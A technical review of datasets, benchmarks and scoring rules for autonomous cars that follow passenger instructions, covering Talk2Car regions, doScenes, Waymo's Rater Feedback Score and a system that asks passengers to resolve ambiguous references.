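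The transformer's raw output could be more informative than the mask. During training, the loss for a pixel with output *y* is −log *y* if the pixel is inside the mask and −log(1 − *y*) if it is outside. If similar pixels lie inside the mask in a share *q* of the training examples, the average loss is smallest at *y* = *q*. Two spaces should therefore both get values near 1 if both are always acceptable. If the command fits two men equally well and the box is around each man half the time, their spaces should get values near ½. A Gaussian mixture would put half its probability on each space in both cases, because its total must be 1. Rufus and colleagues did not test whether their model behaves this way, and a value of ½ could also mean that the model is unsure where a region ends. The Pointing Game does not measure this difference, because it uses only the location of the highest value.

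GRiN-Drive extends the region approach to commands that fit several objects. For "Park beside a walking pedestrian", Katsumata and colleagues expect a region beside every walking pedestrian, which makes sense if any of them will do. They also expect two regions for "Pull up right next to pedestrian on the left" when two people are on the left, although a passenger who said this would probably mean one of them. The researchers generated these commands rather than collecting them from passengers. They took phrases that described several objects in an existing dataset, made them singular and inserted them into command templates. The benchmark thus treats an ambiguous reference as permission to choose any matching object, so a car that stopped beside the wrong person would still be inside a correct region.

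Another dataset, from *Action Inference for Destination Prediction in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Kondapally, Yamada and Yanaka, 2024), links each region to a predicted pedestrian action. Workers watched short videos of pedestrians and said what each person would do next. Other workers then imagined being a taxi driver picking that person up. They marked where to stop given one of these predictions, or answered that there was no appropriate destination. If the pedestrian is about to cross the road, the right place to stop may be on the far side.

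With this design, two regions for the same scene can be alternatives that depend on different beliefs. The transformer from Talk2Car-RegSeg, after further training on the new data, handled such alternatives poorly. Of 482 pairs of predictions whose regions overlapped little, it found the right place for both in only 10 and for exactly one in 216. It often seems to have output much the same place whatever the pedestrian was about to do.

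### Regions in moving scenes

Rufus and colleagues also connected their model to a path planner, which steered towards the centre of the predicted region. This can lose the benefit of marking a region. For example, if the region consists of the two spaces on either side of the van, its centre may be on the van.

Jain, Chhangani and colleagues (2023), in *Ground then Navigate*, reduced this risk by steering towards the centre of the largest connected patch. They also dealt with the problem that a single image may not yet show the place a passenger means. When they gave the earlier model a command to turn left and an image with no left turn, it marked an unrelated area.

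The CARLA-NAV dataset comes from the driving simulator CARLA. One person gave a command, a second clicked on the road where the car should go, and a third checked that the recorded drive matched the command. If the destination was out of sight, the second person clicked on intermediate places first. The software turned each click into a 3-by-4-metre rectangle, roughly the size of a car. Each region therefore marks one person's choice with some tolerance around it, and another free space further along the kerb falls outside the region.

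CARLA-NAV has 500 drives for training, 25 for validation and 34 for testing, with 83,297 video frames in all. In validation and testing, the model drives the simulated car, so its mistakes affect the frames it receives next. The new model, which receives eight frames and the path driven so far, completed 72% of the validation drives and 68% of the test drives. The single-image model of Rufus and colleagues, retrained on the same data, completed 44% and 29%. A single-image version with the new model's better image and language features completed 47% of the test drives, so those features account for part of the improvement. The extra frames and the past path account for the rest. With only 34 test drives, each one changes the score by about three percentage points.

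Later work from the same institute again used a single preferred point. In *LeGo-Drive*, Paul, Garg and colleagues (2024) annotated regions for simulated drives but judged predicted goals partly by their distance from the region's centre, which they consider the ideal location in most scenes. Training the goal predictor together with a path planner cut this distance from 2.76 to 1.26 metres for commands that refer to an object. On this measure, a car that stops near the end of a long free stretch of kerb scores worse than one that stops in the middle, but Talk2Car-RegSeg would count both stops as correct.

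## doScenes: several instructions for one recorded drive

For Talk2Car and its extensions, annotators started with a command and indicated where the car should go. For doScenes, which researchers at the University of California, Merced described in December 2024 and released in January 2025, annotators instead watched recorded nuScenes drives and wrote instructions that could have caused them. One drive can therefore have several instructions, but each instruction has only one path, the one the nuScenes driver took.

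### The taxi test

The annotators followed a rule of thumb called the taxi test. They imagined being in a taxi during the recorded drive and asked themselves what, if anything, they would have needed to tell the driver to make the car move as it did in the video. They could word the instruction however they liked. One reads, "Turn left then turn slightly right to avoid the road obstruction."

Many drives need no instruction. A taxi passenger doesn't have to tell the driver to stop at a red light or stay in the lane, so annotators could leave the instruction field blank when the car only did what any driver would have done.

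Five people annotated the first version, which covered all 1,000 nuScenes scenes. Each could write several instructions for a drive, but most drives got only one or two. Two later papers give higher counts. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) reports 3,924 annotations by six people, apparently including blanks, of which 1,423 have a clear connection to the car's path. *doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,450 doScenes instructions for about 2.4 hours of distinct driving. The doScenes creators treat each clip as 12 seconds long, although nuScenes scenes last 20 seconds. On that basis, 2.4 hours is about 720 clips, averaging 3.4 instructions each.

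Annotators also tagged each instruction by whether it refers to static objects, as in "stop at the blue sign", or to moving ones, as in "follow the white van". In the first version, about 53% of instructions referred to no object, 21% to static objects, 15% to moving objects and 9% to both. For the larger version, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues report 64.2%, 23.5%, 11.1% and 6.8%, in the same order. These figures add up to 105.6%, so they cannot all be shares of separate groups. In both versions, more than half of the instructions refer to no object, so they cannot be ambiguous about which man or van the passenger means.

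### Many wordings and one path

Suppose a recorded car pulls in behind a white van and stops. One annotator might write "pull over", another "stop behind the white van" and a third "park at the next free space". A model trained on all three can learn that different instructions may describe the same movement, which is useful because passengers won't all use the same words.

However, the three instructions give the driver different amounts of freedom. A stop twenty metres further on would satisfy "pull over" but not "stop behind the white van". doScenes contains no path that ends there, and nobody judged whether one would be acceptable, so a model that stops there in response to "pull over" gets a large error.

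Annotators can also word their instructions differently because they interpret the drive differently. A car that slows down near a crossing may be giving way to someone or looking for a parking space. An annotator who sees only the movement has to guess which, and two annotators may guess differently. Their instructions would then describe different goals that fit the same few seconds of driving. The tags for static and moving objects do not show whether two instructions differ in this way or are just paraphrases.

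The doScenes paper describes several limits of the dataset. Annotators wrote the instructions after the drives, so the instructions only approximate what a passenger would have said. They cover where the car should go but say little about speed or driving style, so a model trained on them may not respond to a request to drive more gently. In free-flowing traffic, the recorded drive can also continue well beyond what one instruction covers, so the path may match the instruction for the first few seconds and then depend on things the passenger never mentioned.

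Hindsight affects what a model can learn from the instructions, as Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, show with a short piece of probability theory. Let *S* be the situation before the manoeuvre, *A* the path the car then took, and *L′* an instruction that someone wrote after watching it. Changing the instruction afterwards cannot change the drive, so

*P*(*A* | do(*L′* = ℓ), *S*) = *P*(*A* | *S*),

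where "do" means setting the instruction to ℓ by intervention. But the annotator saw the drive, so the instruction still carries information about it, and in general

*P*(*A* | *L′* = ℓ, *S*) ≠ *P*(*A* | *S*).

An annotator who writes "stop right before the crosswalk" knows the car stopped there. A real passenger might only have said "stop here". The longer instruction helps a model predict the recorded path partly because it reveals the outcome. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer don't consider this a reason to reject such data, since a model trained on instructions written after the drive may still learn to follow new ones.

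They also recorded what a passenger said during real drives, and compared it with Google Maps prompts for the same 87 manoeuvres. The passenger used words like "here" and "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres, named a road for only 1% and never gave a distance. This was one passenger in one city, so the percentages may not apply to others. Four people later wrote instructions for the recorded videos, which would allow a direct comparison with what the passenger said live, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not yet published that analysis.

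### Giving the instructions to OpenEMMA

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues were the first to test whether doScenes instructions help a model predict the recorded path. They used OpenEMMA, an open-source driving system that relies on a general model for images and text. The model describes the scene from the front camera, lists two or three important road users and estimates the ego car's intended maneuver. It then predicts speed and curvature for ten steps, and the software converts these values into a path. The ten steps would cover five seconds at the half-second spacing that Roy and colleagues later used for OpenEMMA.

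The researchers added each instruction to the prompt for the scene description, after the words "The passenger says". They told the model to prioritize the instruction unless it was unsafe, in which case it should briefly explain the problem and choose the safest alternative. They left out blank annotations and instructions that would not change the car's movement. They chose LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B because OpenEMMA already supported it and it runs locally. The model is small and old by late-2026 standards, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

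When a drive had several instructions, the researchers ran OpenEMMA separately with each one and calculated the ADE between the predicted and recorded paths. They took the lowest, average and highest error for each drive, then averaged each of the three over all drives. The table compares these averages with the result of a run without instructions.

| Mean ADE | No instruction | Best wording | Average wording | Worst wording |
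| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 849 scenes | 6,201.443 m | 9.999 m | 78.527 m | 151.420 m |
| Without the outliers | 2.879 m | 2.732 m | 2.929 m | 3.11 m |

An average error of 6.2 kilometres on a path lasting a few seconds comes from a few wildly wrong predictions. The researchers removed them by dropping the 2.5% of scenes with the highest errors, or about twenty scenes. Judging from the table, these scenes were off by about 250 kilometres each in the run without instructions and about 3 kilometres each in the run with them.

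This is the source of the study's most striking result, a 98.7% reduction in mean error. Instructions made extreme failures less frequent or less severe. Many of these failures occurred when the car should have stood still for a long time, and an instruction to wait for the light may have kept the model from predicting movement. But no run included an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, so the benefit may have come from the extra text itself rather than its meaning.

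The other reported gain, 5.1%, is the drop in error from 2.879 metres without an instruction to 2.732 metres with the best wording. With the average wording, the error was 2.929 metres, 1.7% worse than with no instruction. The original baselines of the public doScenes challenge come from the same experiment, with 2.879 metres as the history-only score and 2.929 metres as the instruction score. The challenge therefore shows a loss of 0.050 metres where the paper reports a 5.1% gain, because its instruction score uses the average wording instead of the best.

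The average is the better guide to what a passenger could expect, because finding the best wording requires comparing every predicted path with the recorded drive, which doesn't exist yet when a passenger speaks.

Choosing the best of several runs lowers the error even when wording has no effect, because language models can give different outputs for the same input. The researchers ran each instruction only once. If every drive had two instructions and the error varied between runs in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lower of the two errors would average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the mean. Chance alone would then produce the observed gap of 0.197 metres between the average and best wordings if σ were about 0.35 metres. Nobody has reported how much OpenEMMA's error varies on repeated runs of these scenes, so chance could account for some or all of the gap. A fair comparison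 would also have taken the best of an equal number of runs without an instruction.

### What made an instruction "good"

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also grouped the instructions by length and by the objects they referred to. The table gives the errors with outliers removed.

| Instruction | ADE without it | ADE with it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 words | 3.001 m | 3.323 m | +0.322 m |
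| 5–8 words | 3.002 m | 3.076 m | +0.074 m |
| 9–12 words | 2.916 m | 2.887 m | −0.029 m |
| 13–18 words | 2.925 m | 2.902 m | −0.023 m |
| 19 words or more | 2.795 m | 2.784 m | −0.011 m |
| Refers to no object | 3.014 m | 3.397 m | +0.383 m |
| Static objects only | 3.054 m | 3.027 m | −0.027 m |
| Moving objects only | 2.830 m | 2.764 m | −0.066 m |
| Static and moving objects | 2.829 m | 2.783 m | −0.046 m |

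They conclude that instructions of 9 to 12 words help most, and that references to moving objects, such as "Follow the yellow car", give the model useful cues. The improvements in these groups are only 1 to 7 centimetres. The harm from short instructions and from those that mention no object is much larger and harder to dismiss as chance, which suggests that the text did influence the path.

Part of the difference between the groups' errors existed before the model received any instruction. Drives annotated with instructions of 19 words or more had an error of 2.795 metres when the model was given no instruction, so they were already easier to predict. Drives whose instructions mention moving objects were also easier to predict without them. Longer instructions are also probably more likely to mention objects, since it takes more words to mention a van than to say "turn left". The published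 figures do not separate the effect of length from the effect of mentioning objects.

Latitude could explain part of the pattern, because "turn left" fits many paths and a longer instruction narrows them down, often with details that the annotator took from the recording. Latitude does not explain why a short instruction made the prediction worse than no instruction, but timing might. The model received the instruction for each of its predictions during the drive, so it could receive "turn left" well before the car came to the junction. If it then predicted an immediate turn, its path would diverge from the recorded one.

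The result for moving objects has another problem. The doScenes paper warns that open-loop evaluation does not work for these instructions, because what the car should do depends on how other road users move after the passenger has spoken. A model told to follow the yellow car has to predict where that car will go. If the yellow car turns unexpectedly, the model gets a high error even if it planned a path to follow it.

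Two scenes show larger effects than the averages. In one, OpenEMMA planned a path towards pedestrians on a crossing when it had no instruction, but planned to stop when told to stop at the right-hand curb just before the crosswalk. In the other, it planned a left turn into oncoming traffic until it was given the instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green", which changed the plan to a straight path. Although the researchers selected these examples, the two scenes suggest that an instruction can sometimes prevent a dangerous plan even if the average error hardly changes.

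### The doScenes challenge

Mi3 Lab, the group behind doScenes, invited other researchers to do better in a public challenge that ran from February to May 2026. Entrants received camera images, a detailed map, the car's last two seconds of movement and an instruction. They had to predict the next six seconds. Besides ADE, the rules define an instruction conditioning gain,

ΔADE = ADE without the instruction − ADE with the instruction,

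so a positive value means that the instruction helped. The lab expected clear gains, especially where several futures were plausible.

*A DVDrive Approach for doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry and gives the final ranking on hidden test drives.

| Entry | ADE | Error at the end point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without instructions | 7.1086 m | 13.8567 m |
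| Baseline with instructions | 7.2046 m | 13.9224 m |
| MIC Lab (the winner) | 2.0913 m | 5.5946 m |
| NudgeVAD | 2.6774 m | 5.5673 m |
| UCF UrbanITY Lab | 2.7577 m | 6.3753 m |
| why | 3.3309 m | 8.1090 m |

The baselines are more than twice as high as those originally announced. The challenge used different drives from the OpenEMMA study and probably a longer horizon, although one more second seems too little to explain the whole increase. The entrants' scores should therefore be compared with 7.1 and 7.2 metres, not 2.9. The instruction still made the baseline slightly worse, this time by 0.096 metres.

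The winner's error is 71% below that of the baseline with instructions, but this gap does not measure how much the instructions helped, because Fu and colleagues trained their model on nuScenes drives with doScenes instructions, while the OpenEMMA baseline used a general model without such training. They also changed how the model combines the camera views. On the validation drives, this change lowered their average error over the first three seconds from 0.372 to 0.358 metres, with instructions in both cases. They report no run without instructions.

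During training, they picked one of a drive's instructions at random each time the drive came up. This makes good use of the several instructions doScenes has for each drive, because the model has to produce the same path for each wording. It also trains the model to treat vague and detailed instructions as requests for exactly the same path.

The runner-up, *NudgeVAD* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2026), measured the contribution of language directly. It builds on VAD, a planner that predicts three paths and selects one according to a simple command (left, right or straight). Yang and colleagues derived this command from the map and the car's past movement. They kept the planner fixed and trained a separate component to adjust its path in response to the instruction.

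Adding these commands lowered the initial planner's error from 3.146 to 2.957 metres. But further training without any language lowered it to 2.729 metres, and adding instructions to that planner reduced the error by only another 3 millimetres. When the researchers replaced the commands with random ones in both training and testing, language helped much more, reducing the error by 0.312 metres, from 3.118 to 2.806.

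The sentences may therefore have helped mainly by giving the general direction of travel. Even with a full instruction, the planner with random commands did worse than the planner with reliable commands and no language. Either differences such as stopping behind the van or just past it had little effect on these scores, or the model could not handle them. Yang and colleagues add that a path with a lower ADE did not always follow the instruction better.

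### Does a lower error mean that the model understood?

A model can come closer to the recorded path without understanding the instruction. For example, extra text in the prompt might make it more cautious, which lowers the error whenever the recorded driver was also cautious. A model that understands the instruction can still get a higher error, for example by turning slightly earlier than the driver did. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that ADE cannot be used to confirm that a model understood the instruction, since the driver's path was only one of many reasonable paths.

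Roy and colleagues tested the inference by giving models the wrong instruction. They used doPlan, a later dataset from the same lab. It also uses the taxi test, but its driving segments last from 30 seconds to more than eight minutes, so instructions can cover several stages of a drive. They gave four models the correct instruction, an unrelated one from another drive, or an altered version of the correct one, with "right lane" changed to "left lane", for example. The table shows the ADE over five seconds for 4,315 instructions.

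| Model | None | Correct | Unrelated | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEMMA | 3.342 m | 3.307 m | 3.359 m | 3.340 m |
| AutoVLA | 2.663 m | 2.784 m | 2.846 m | 2.872 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.979 m | 2.100 m | 2.106 m | 2.081 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.451 m | 1.834 m | 1.816 m | 1.858 m |

Only OpenEMMA did better with the correct instruction than with none, and altering the instruction raised its error by 3 centimetres. Alpamayo 2.0 had a slightly lower error with an unrelated sentence than with the correct instruction.

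Much of this similarity would remain even if the models understood the instructions perfectly. The manoeuvres that the researchers could match to an instruction began a median of 24.6 seconds after the prediction started, and only 9.8% began within the five seconds that the models predicted. If the turn is half a minute away, "turn left" and "turn right" may both mean driving straight on for now. doScenes has shorter drives, so the problem should be smaller there.

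The researchers therefore also measured whether reversing "left" and "right" in an instruction changed the direction of the predicted path. For turns less than five seconds away, AutoVLA's path clearly shifted towards the requested side, while OpenEMMA's showed almost no shift. Yet the correct instruction had lowered OpenEMMA's ADE by 1.1% and raised AutoVLA's by 4.5%. Ranking the models by improvement in ADE would place OpenEMMA first, even though its path barely changed with the requested direction.

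Martinez-Sanchez and Greer found a similar mismatch with Alpamayo 2 Super after training it on drives with Google Maps prompts. On passenger drives, its ADE was 0.693 metres with the instruction and 0.686 without, which is well within the margin of error. They then tested it on 321 recorded approaches to intersections for which they had noted the legal manoeuvres. They kept the camera images and past movement fixed and asked for legal manoeuvres the driver had not made.

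At 15 metres from the stop line, the model planned the requested alternative in 55% of cases, 31 percentage points more than when it received no instruction. The ADE had not shown this ability, partly because it also covers driving long before a turn. But at the stop line itself, the model followed only 4% of the requests for an alternative, so it did not follow instructions reliably. This rose to 34% when the researchers gave the model repeated images and a stationary history, as if the car were parked, so its response seems to have depended on the recorded approach.

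Unlike the doScenes scoring, this method can give credit for a manoeuvre the driver never made, but only for broad manoeuvres. The test sorts the predicted path into left, right or straight by its final heading, so it wouldn't show whether a car had stopped behind the correct van.

*Language2Drive* (2026) extends the idea to other choices, with 241 pairs of mutually exclusive instructions, each pair for one recorded situation. Of these, 76 are about stopping or going and 165 are about speed, which doScenes instructions rarely mention. The evaluation checks features of the predicted path against the instruction, so both instructions in a pair can have a correct response even though the driver made only one choice.

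*Cartender* (2026) generates alternatives that are missing from the training data. At selected moments in a recorded drive, a model that processes images and text proposes other things the car could have done, with instructions for them. Software then turns the proposals into smooth paths that start with the car's real position and speed. These could include a path to the second parking space that a single recording leaves out, but passing the software's checks does not show that the paths are good driving.

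## Waymo's rater-scored paths: several graded answers to one situation

doScenes contains only the path the driver took, so it cannot show how good another path would have been. The robotaxi company Waymo addressed this in WOD-E2E, its open dataset for end-to-end driving, where raters gave marks out of ten to three different paths for the same moment. The marks are for good driving, since no passenger gives the car an instruction.

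*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras around the car. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours. Waymo has released the raters' scores only for the validation set, and they cover one moment in each segment.

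The segments show rare events, such as a flock of birds on the road or a rider falling off a scooter. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules flagged 0.1% as unusual, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.

### How raters chose and graded the paths

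Labellers watched the whole segment and chose the earliest moment when the difficulty was visible and the car had begun to respond. A motion-prediction model then generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software sorted these by driving decisions, such as changes of speed or lane, and gave the labellers a varied sample, usually of fewer than 12 paths, from which they kept three. At least one had to be appropriate, while the other two had to show different behaviour and could be worse.

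Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Deductions added up when a path had several faults. A path with one near miss can score 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path.

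Raters could also see how other road users moved after the chosen moment. This helps them spot collisions, but it may make sensible caution look needless. If a pedestrian at the kerb never stepped out, a rater might lower the score of a path that slowed down as a precaution.

Each path has only one score, so the dataset does not show whether raters disagreed. The three paths are alternatives selected for their variety, unlike the three marks in Talk2Car-Destination, which came from three workers answering the same question.

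### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a predicted path with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated path has a rectangular tolerance zone around its position at each time, and a prediction inside the zone gets that path's full score.

At 3 seconds, the zone extends 1 metre to either side of the rated position and 4 metres ahead and behind. At 5 seconds, it extends 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Waymo made the zone long because cameras judge depth poorly. These limits apply if the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster. For a starting speed *v* between 1.4 and 11 metres per second, they are multiplied by

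scale(*v*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4),

and at lower speeds they are halved.

Outside the zone, credit falls quickly. Let *d* be the prediction's distance from the rated position divided by the limit in that direction, taking whichever of the lengthwise and sideways ratios is larger. A path with score *s* then gives a credit of

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0).

The score falls to a tenth of its value at twice the limit. A path rated 10 is worth 4 points at about 1.4 times the limit.

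In the paper's version, the prediction receives the highest credit from any of the three paths at each of the two times. The RFS is the average of these two credits, raised to 4 if it is lower. The leaderboard averages the RFS over 11 scenario types.

Suppose the car is travelling at 6.2 metres per second (about 22 km/h) when a plastic bag blows along the kerb. Path A continues at the same speed and scores 10. Path B brakes for the bag and scores 8, losing one point for needless braking and one for inefficiency. The third path swerves far to the left. A program predicts gentle braking in the same lane as A and B, so the third path gives it almost no credit. The scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, which makes the lengthwise limits 3.0 and 5.4 metres.

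| | Path A (score 10) | Path B (score 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from prediction at 3 s | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Distance ÷ limit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Credit at 3 s | 10 | 8 |
| Distance from prediction at 5 s | 8.1 m | 2.7 m |
| Distance ÷ limit | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit at 5 s | 3.2 | 8 |

The highest credits are 10 and 8, so the RFS is 9. If the raters had kept path A but not path B, the RFS would be (10 + 3.2)/2 = 6.6.

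Waymo's challenge page describes a slightly different rule, which uses the score of the closest rated path instead of the highest credit. The prediction is closer to B at both times, so this rule gives it 8. *NTR* (2026), which describes a planner tested on the benchmark, also uses the closest path and appears to apply the minimum of 4 at each time separately. These differences should not affect rankings where Waymo scores every entry, but they could affect comparisons between teams that calculate their own scores.

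The minimum score of 4 doesn't distinguish a bad path from an unrated one. In one example from Xu and colleagues, one of the three rated paths stays in the lane and another changes lanes. The predicted path goes between these two at high speed and gets 4. A sensible path unlike all three would also get 4, and so would one that causes a collision.

### Challenge results and displacement error

The first challenge ran from 31 March to 22 May 2025, according to Waymo (2025). Entrants predicted the car's path over the next five seconds from camera images, its past movement and a route direction. Waymo ranked them by RFS and broke ties by ADE, measured here from the highest-rated path, which may differ from the recorded drive.

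The highest-scoring entry was *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), with a reported RFS of 7.99, but its team received a special mention instead of the prize because the rules excluded residents of Quebec. First place officially went to Feng and Alahi, whose entry, described in *Technical Report for UniPlan*, scored 7.78. *HMVLM* (2025) describes the second-placed entry, which scored 7.74, about 0.2 points above the public baseline.

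Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but its leaderboards stayed open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page. *FROST-Drive* (2026) compares its own result with five others, including one from RAP, a later planner by a team that included Feng and Alahi.

| Model | RFS | ADE over 5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAP | 8.043 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |
| ViT-Adapter-GRU | 7.849 | 2.89 m |
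| UniPlan | 7.780 | 2.84 m |
| HMVLM | 7.737 | 3.07 m |

FROST-Drive has the third-best RFS and the worst ADE. Its developers trained it on a loss based on the RFS and accepted a larger distance error. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild tendency for models with a better ADE to have a better RFS.

They consider the RFS a better guide to driving quality than ADE, and a simulation gives some support for this. In the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), they simulated a car following the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, then checked which path did best on measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. The path with the best RFS was also the best on these measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for ADE. Because the car followed the rated paths themselves, this mainly tests the raters' judgement and gives little evidence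 about whether the tolerance zones give the right credit to a path that nobody rated.

Scores rose slowly during 2026. *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.079 in May. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reached 8.135 in October, the highest published result. Seo and Joa added a controller to Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path. It raised the score from 8.236 to 8.303 on validation moments kept out of training, so most of the performance came from the existing model. The two best test results differ by 0.056 points, or about one extra point every 18 scenes.

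### Unsafe paths with high scores

According to Rowe and colleagues, the recorded drives score only 8.13 on the validation set. Some of these drives may have been poor, but a good drive also loses points when it differs from all three rated paths. A program that scores above 8.13 has therefore not necessarily driven better than the recorded car.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared RFS with people's judgements of safety. The researchers chose 151 validation scenes and asked people whether a planner's path introduced any danger that the recorded drive did not. Even in the group of paths with the highest RFS, people judged that 40% did. Four of the researchers also worked on DriveMA, which had done well on the benchmark they were criticising.

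In one scene, the recorded car gives way to a cyclist and the planner doesn't, but the planner still scores 10 because a path rated 10 doesn't give way either. In another, the recorded car stays still for five seconds, while the planner and a path rated 10 both creep into a junction. The tolerance zone causes a different failure on a bend, where a planner heading for the edge of the road also scores 10.

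The 40% figure is not an accident rate. Sun and colleagues told annotators to be cautious and to include possible future risks, and they treated the recorded drive as the standard. A rater who thought the recorded car had waited too long could reasonably prefer a path that moved off. But the bend is a failure of the scoring rule, regardless of how cautious a driver should be.

### Left, right or straight

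The only commands in WOD-E2E are the route directions left, right and straight. Waymo derived them from where the car went over the next ten seconds. They cover choices such as which way to go at a junction, but not lane changes, speed or steering around an obstacle. "Park near him" has no equivalent, so if Joe is standing further along the same road, the command is "straight" whether the car stops for him or drives past.

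None of the five grading criteria measures whether the car did what someone wanted. Raters could mark a path down for leaving the route, but in one snowy scene from the paper, the rated paths include both going straight and turning left. Rowe and colleagues found that their model did slightly better when they removed the route direction at the prediction stage. A high RFS is therefore almost no evidence that a model understands language.

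The scores allow more than one acceptable way to drive. If raters give 10 both to a path that waits behind a bus and to one that passes it safely, a program can choose either without losing points. However, the scores cannot be used to determine whether a passenger meant one of the two.

### Grading paths for a spoken command

Unlike unweighted destination marks, grades would show which places are better. For "park near him", raters might give 10 to the free space beside Joe, 7 to a space twenty metres further on, and 3 to a stop that blocks a cycle lane. Two places with a score of 10 would suggest that either is equally good, provided the raters agreed on which man was Joe.

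If the raters disagreed, their average grade would be misleading. Suppose a command fits two men equally well. Half the raters give 10 to a space beside the first man and 0 to a space beside the second, while the other half do the opposite. Both spaces average 5, although no rater considers either mediocre. Raters would need to record which man they had in mind, and the dataset would need to keep their individual grades. Someone would also have to ask the person who gave the command what they meant, because the raters can only judge what the words allow.

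The candidate paths would have to cover these different meanings. Waymo's method varies speed and sideways movement, so all 64 paths could pass Joe without stopping. A method for spoken commands could identify every person the words might describe, find places to stop near each one and generate paths to those places. The paths would often have to be longer than five seconds, since the passenger may mention a man well before the car reaches him.

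Raters would also need separate scales for safe driving and for following the command. On one combined scale, a smooth drive to the wrong man could score the same as a slightly clumsy drive to the right one. The tolerance zones would have to change too, because at 5 seconds and full size, Waymo's zone extends 7.2 metres ahead of the rated position. A path that stops in the next parking space could get full credit, even if another car is already there.

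Judging paths need not take prohibitively long. Sun and colleagues' annotators took about 7 seconds on average to compare one planner's path with the recorded drive. At that speed, three raters could judge three paths for each of Talk2Car's 2,447 test commands in about 43 hours combined. Grading on several scales would take longer than answering one question about danger, and the estimate excludes generating the paths and training the raters.

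Training seems to improve agreement between raters. The three researchers who labelled the scenes for Sun and colleagues reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two annotators from outside the project agreed less, partly because they had trouble picturing the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. Two of the researchers had also been inconsistent at first, and improved after the instructions included more examples. For spoken commands, those examples would have to allow for real ambiguity, or raters would learn to agree on one meaning where passengers might intend several.

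## The Uncertainty Resolving System: asking the passenger which object was meant

When a command has several possible meanings, the car can ask the passenger which one is right. Deruyttere and colleagues took this approach in a 2021 paper with their Uncertainty Resolving System (URS), which comes from the same group at KU Leuven in Belgium as Talk2Car-Destination. When it is uncertain which object a command refers to, URS highlights the candidates on a touch screen. It can also add a question, such as "Do you mean the person with black dress, or the person with blue shirt?"

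### From probabilities to a list of candidates

URS needs another program to find the objects in the camera image and give each a probability of being the one the passenger meant. Deruyttere and colleagues used a program much like the one that supplies PDPC, but URS also uses the less probable objects.

The probabilities themselves can mislead, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling is one way to correct this. It divides every object's score *z* by a number τ before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

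*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ).

If two men score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at τ = 1, but 62% and 38% at τ = 2. The order never changes, so the same man still ranks first, but with a lower probability. Another correction is to train several copies of the program from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and average their probabilities.

URS then needs a rule for when to ask. One rule the researchers tested selects objects from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds that of the rest. If one object is enough, the car acts without asking. The car would therefore ask about two men with probabilities of 50% each, but not 51% and 49%. Other rules keep every object whose probability is above a fixed threshold, or group objects with similar probabilities and ask if the top group has more than one member.

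The rule that worked best was ensemble voting. Each copy votes for the object it rates most probable, regardless of how high that probability is. If the vote is not unanimous, the car asks the passenger which object was meant. The candidates are the objects that received votes, so four copies can produce at most four candidates.

The researchers wanted short lists because a passenger has little time to choose. They considered only combinations of methods that showed at most five objects, could reach more than 75% accuracy with the passenger's help, and were right about 80% of the time or more when they did not ask. Without the limit of five, the possible accuracy rose as high as 93.17%, but the lists became too long to be useful. All ten combinations they report use ensemble voting, and none uses temperature scaling.

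They chose two of these for further tests. One has four copies, each considering the 16 objects the detector is most confident about. The other has five copies and 64 objects, but it first predicts from the command what kind of object the passenger means and drops objects of any other kind. This prediction is right for 92.0% of the validation commands, but a wrong prediction can remove the object the passenger meant.

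### How often the car asks

When URS asks, it shows an average of 2.32 objects with four copies and 2.38 with five. Deruyttere and colleagues do not state how often it asks, but the rate can be calculated from their other figures. With four copies, URS picks the right object without asking in 45.7% of all validation commands. It is right in 81.3% of the cases where it does not ask, so it acts without asking on 0.457/0.813 = 56% of the commands and asks about the other 44%. The same calculation gives all the outcomes in the table.

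| Outcome, per 100 validation commands | Four copies | Five copies with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not ask, has the right object | 45.7 | 49.7 |
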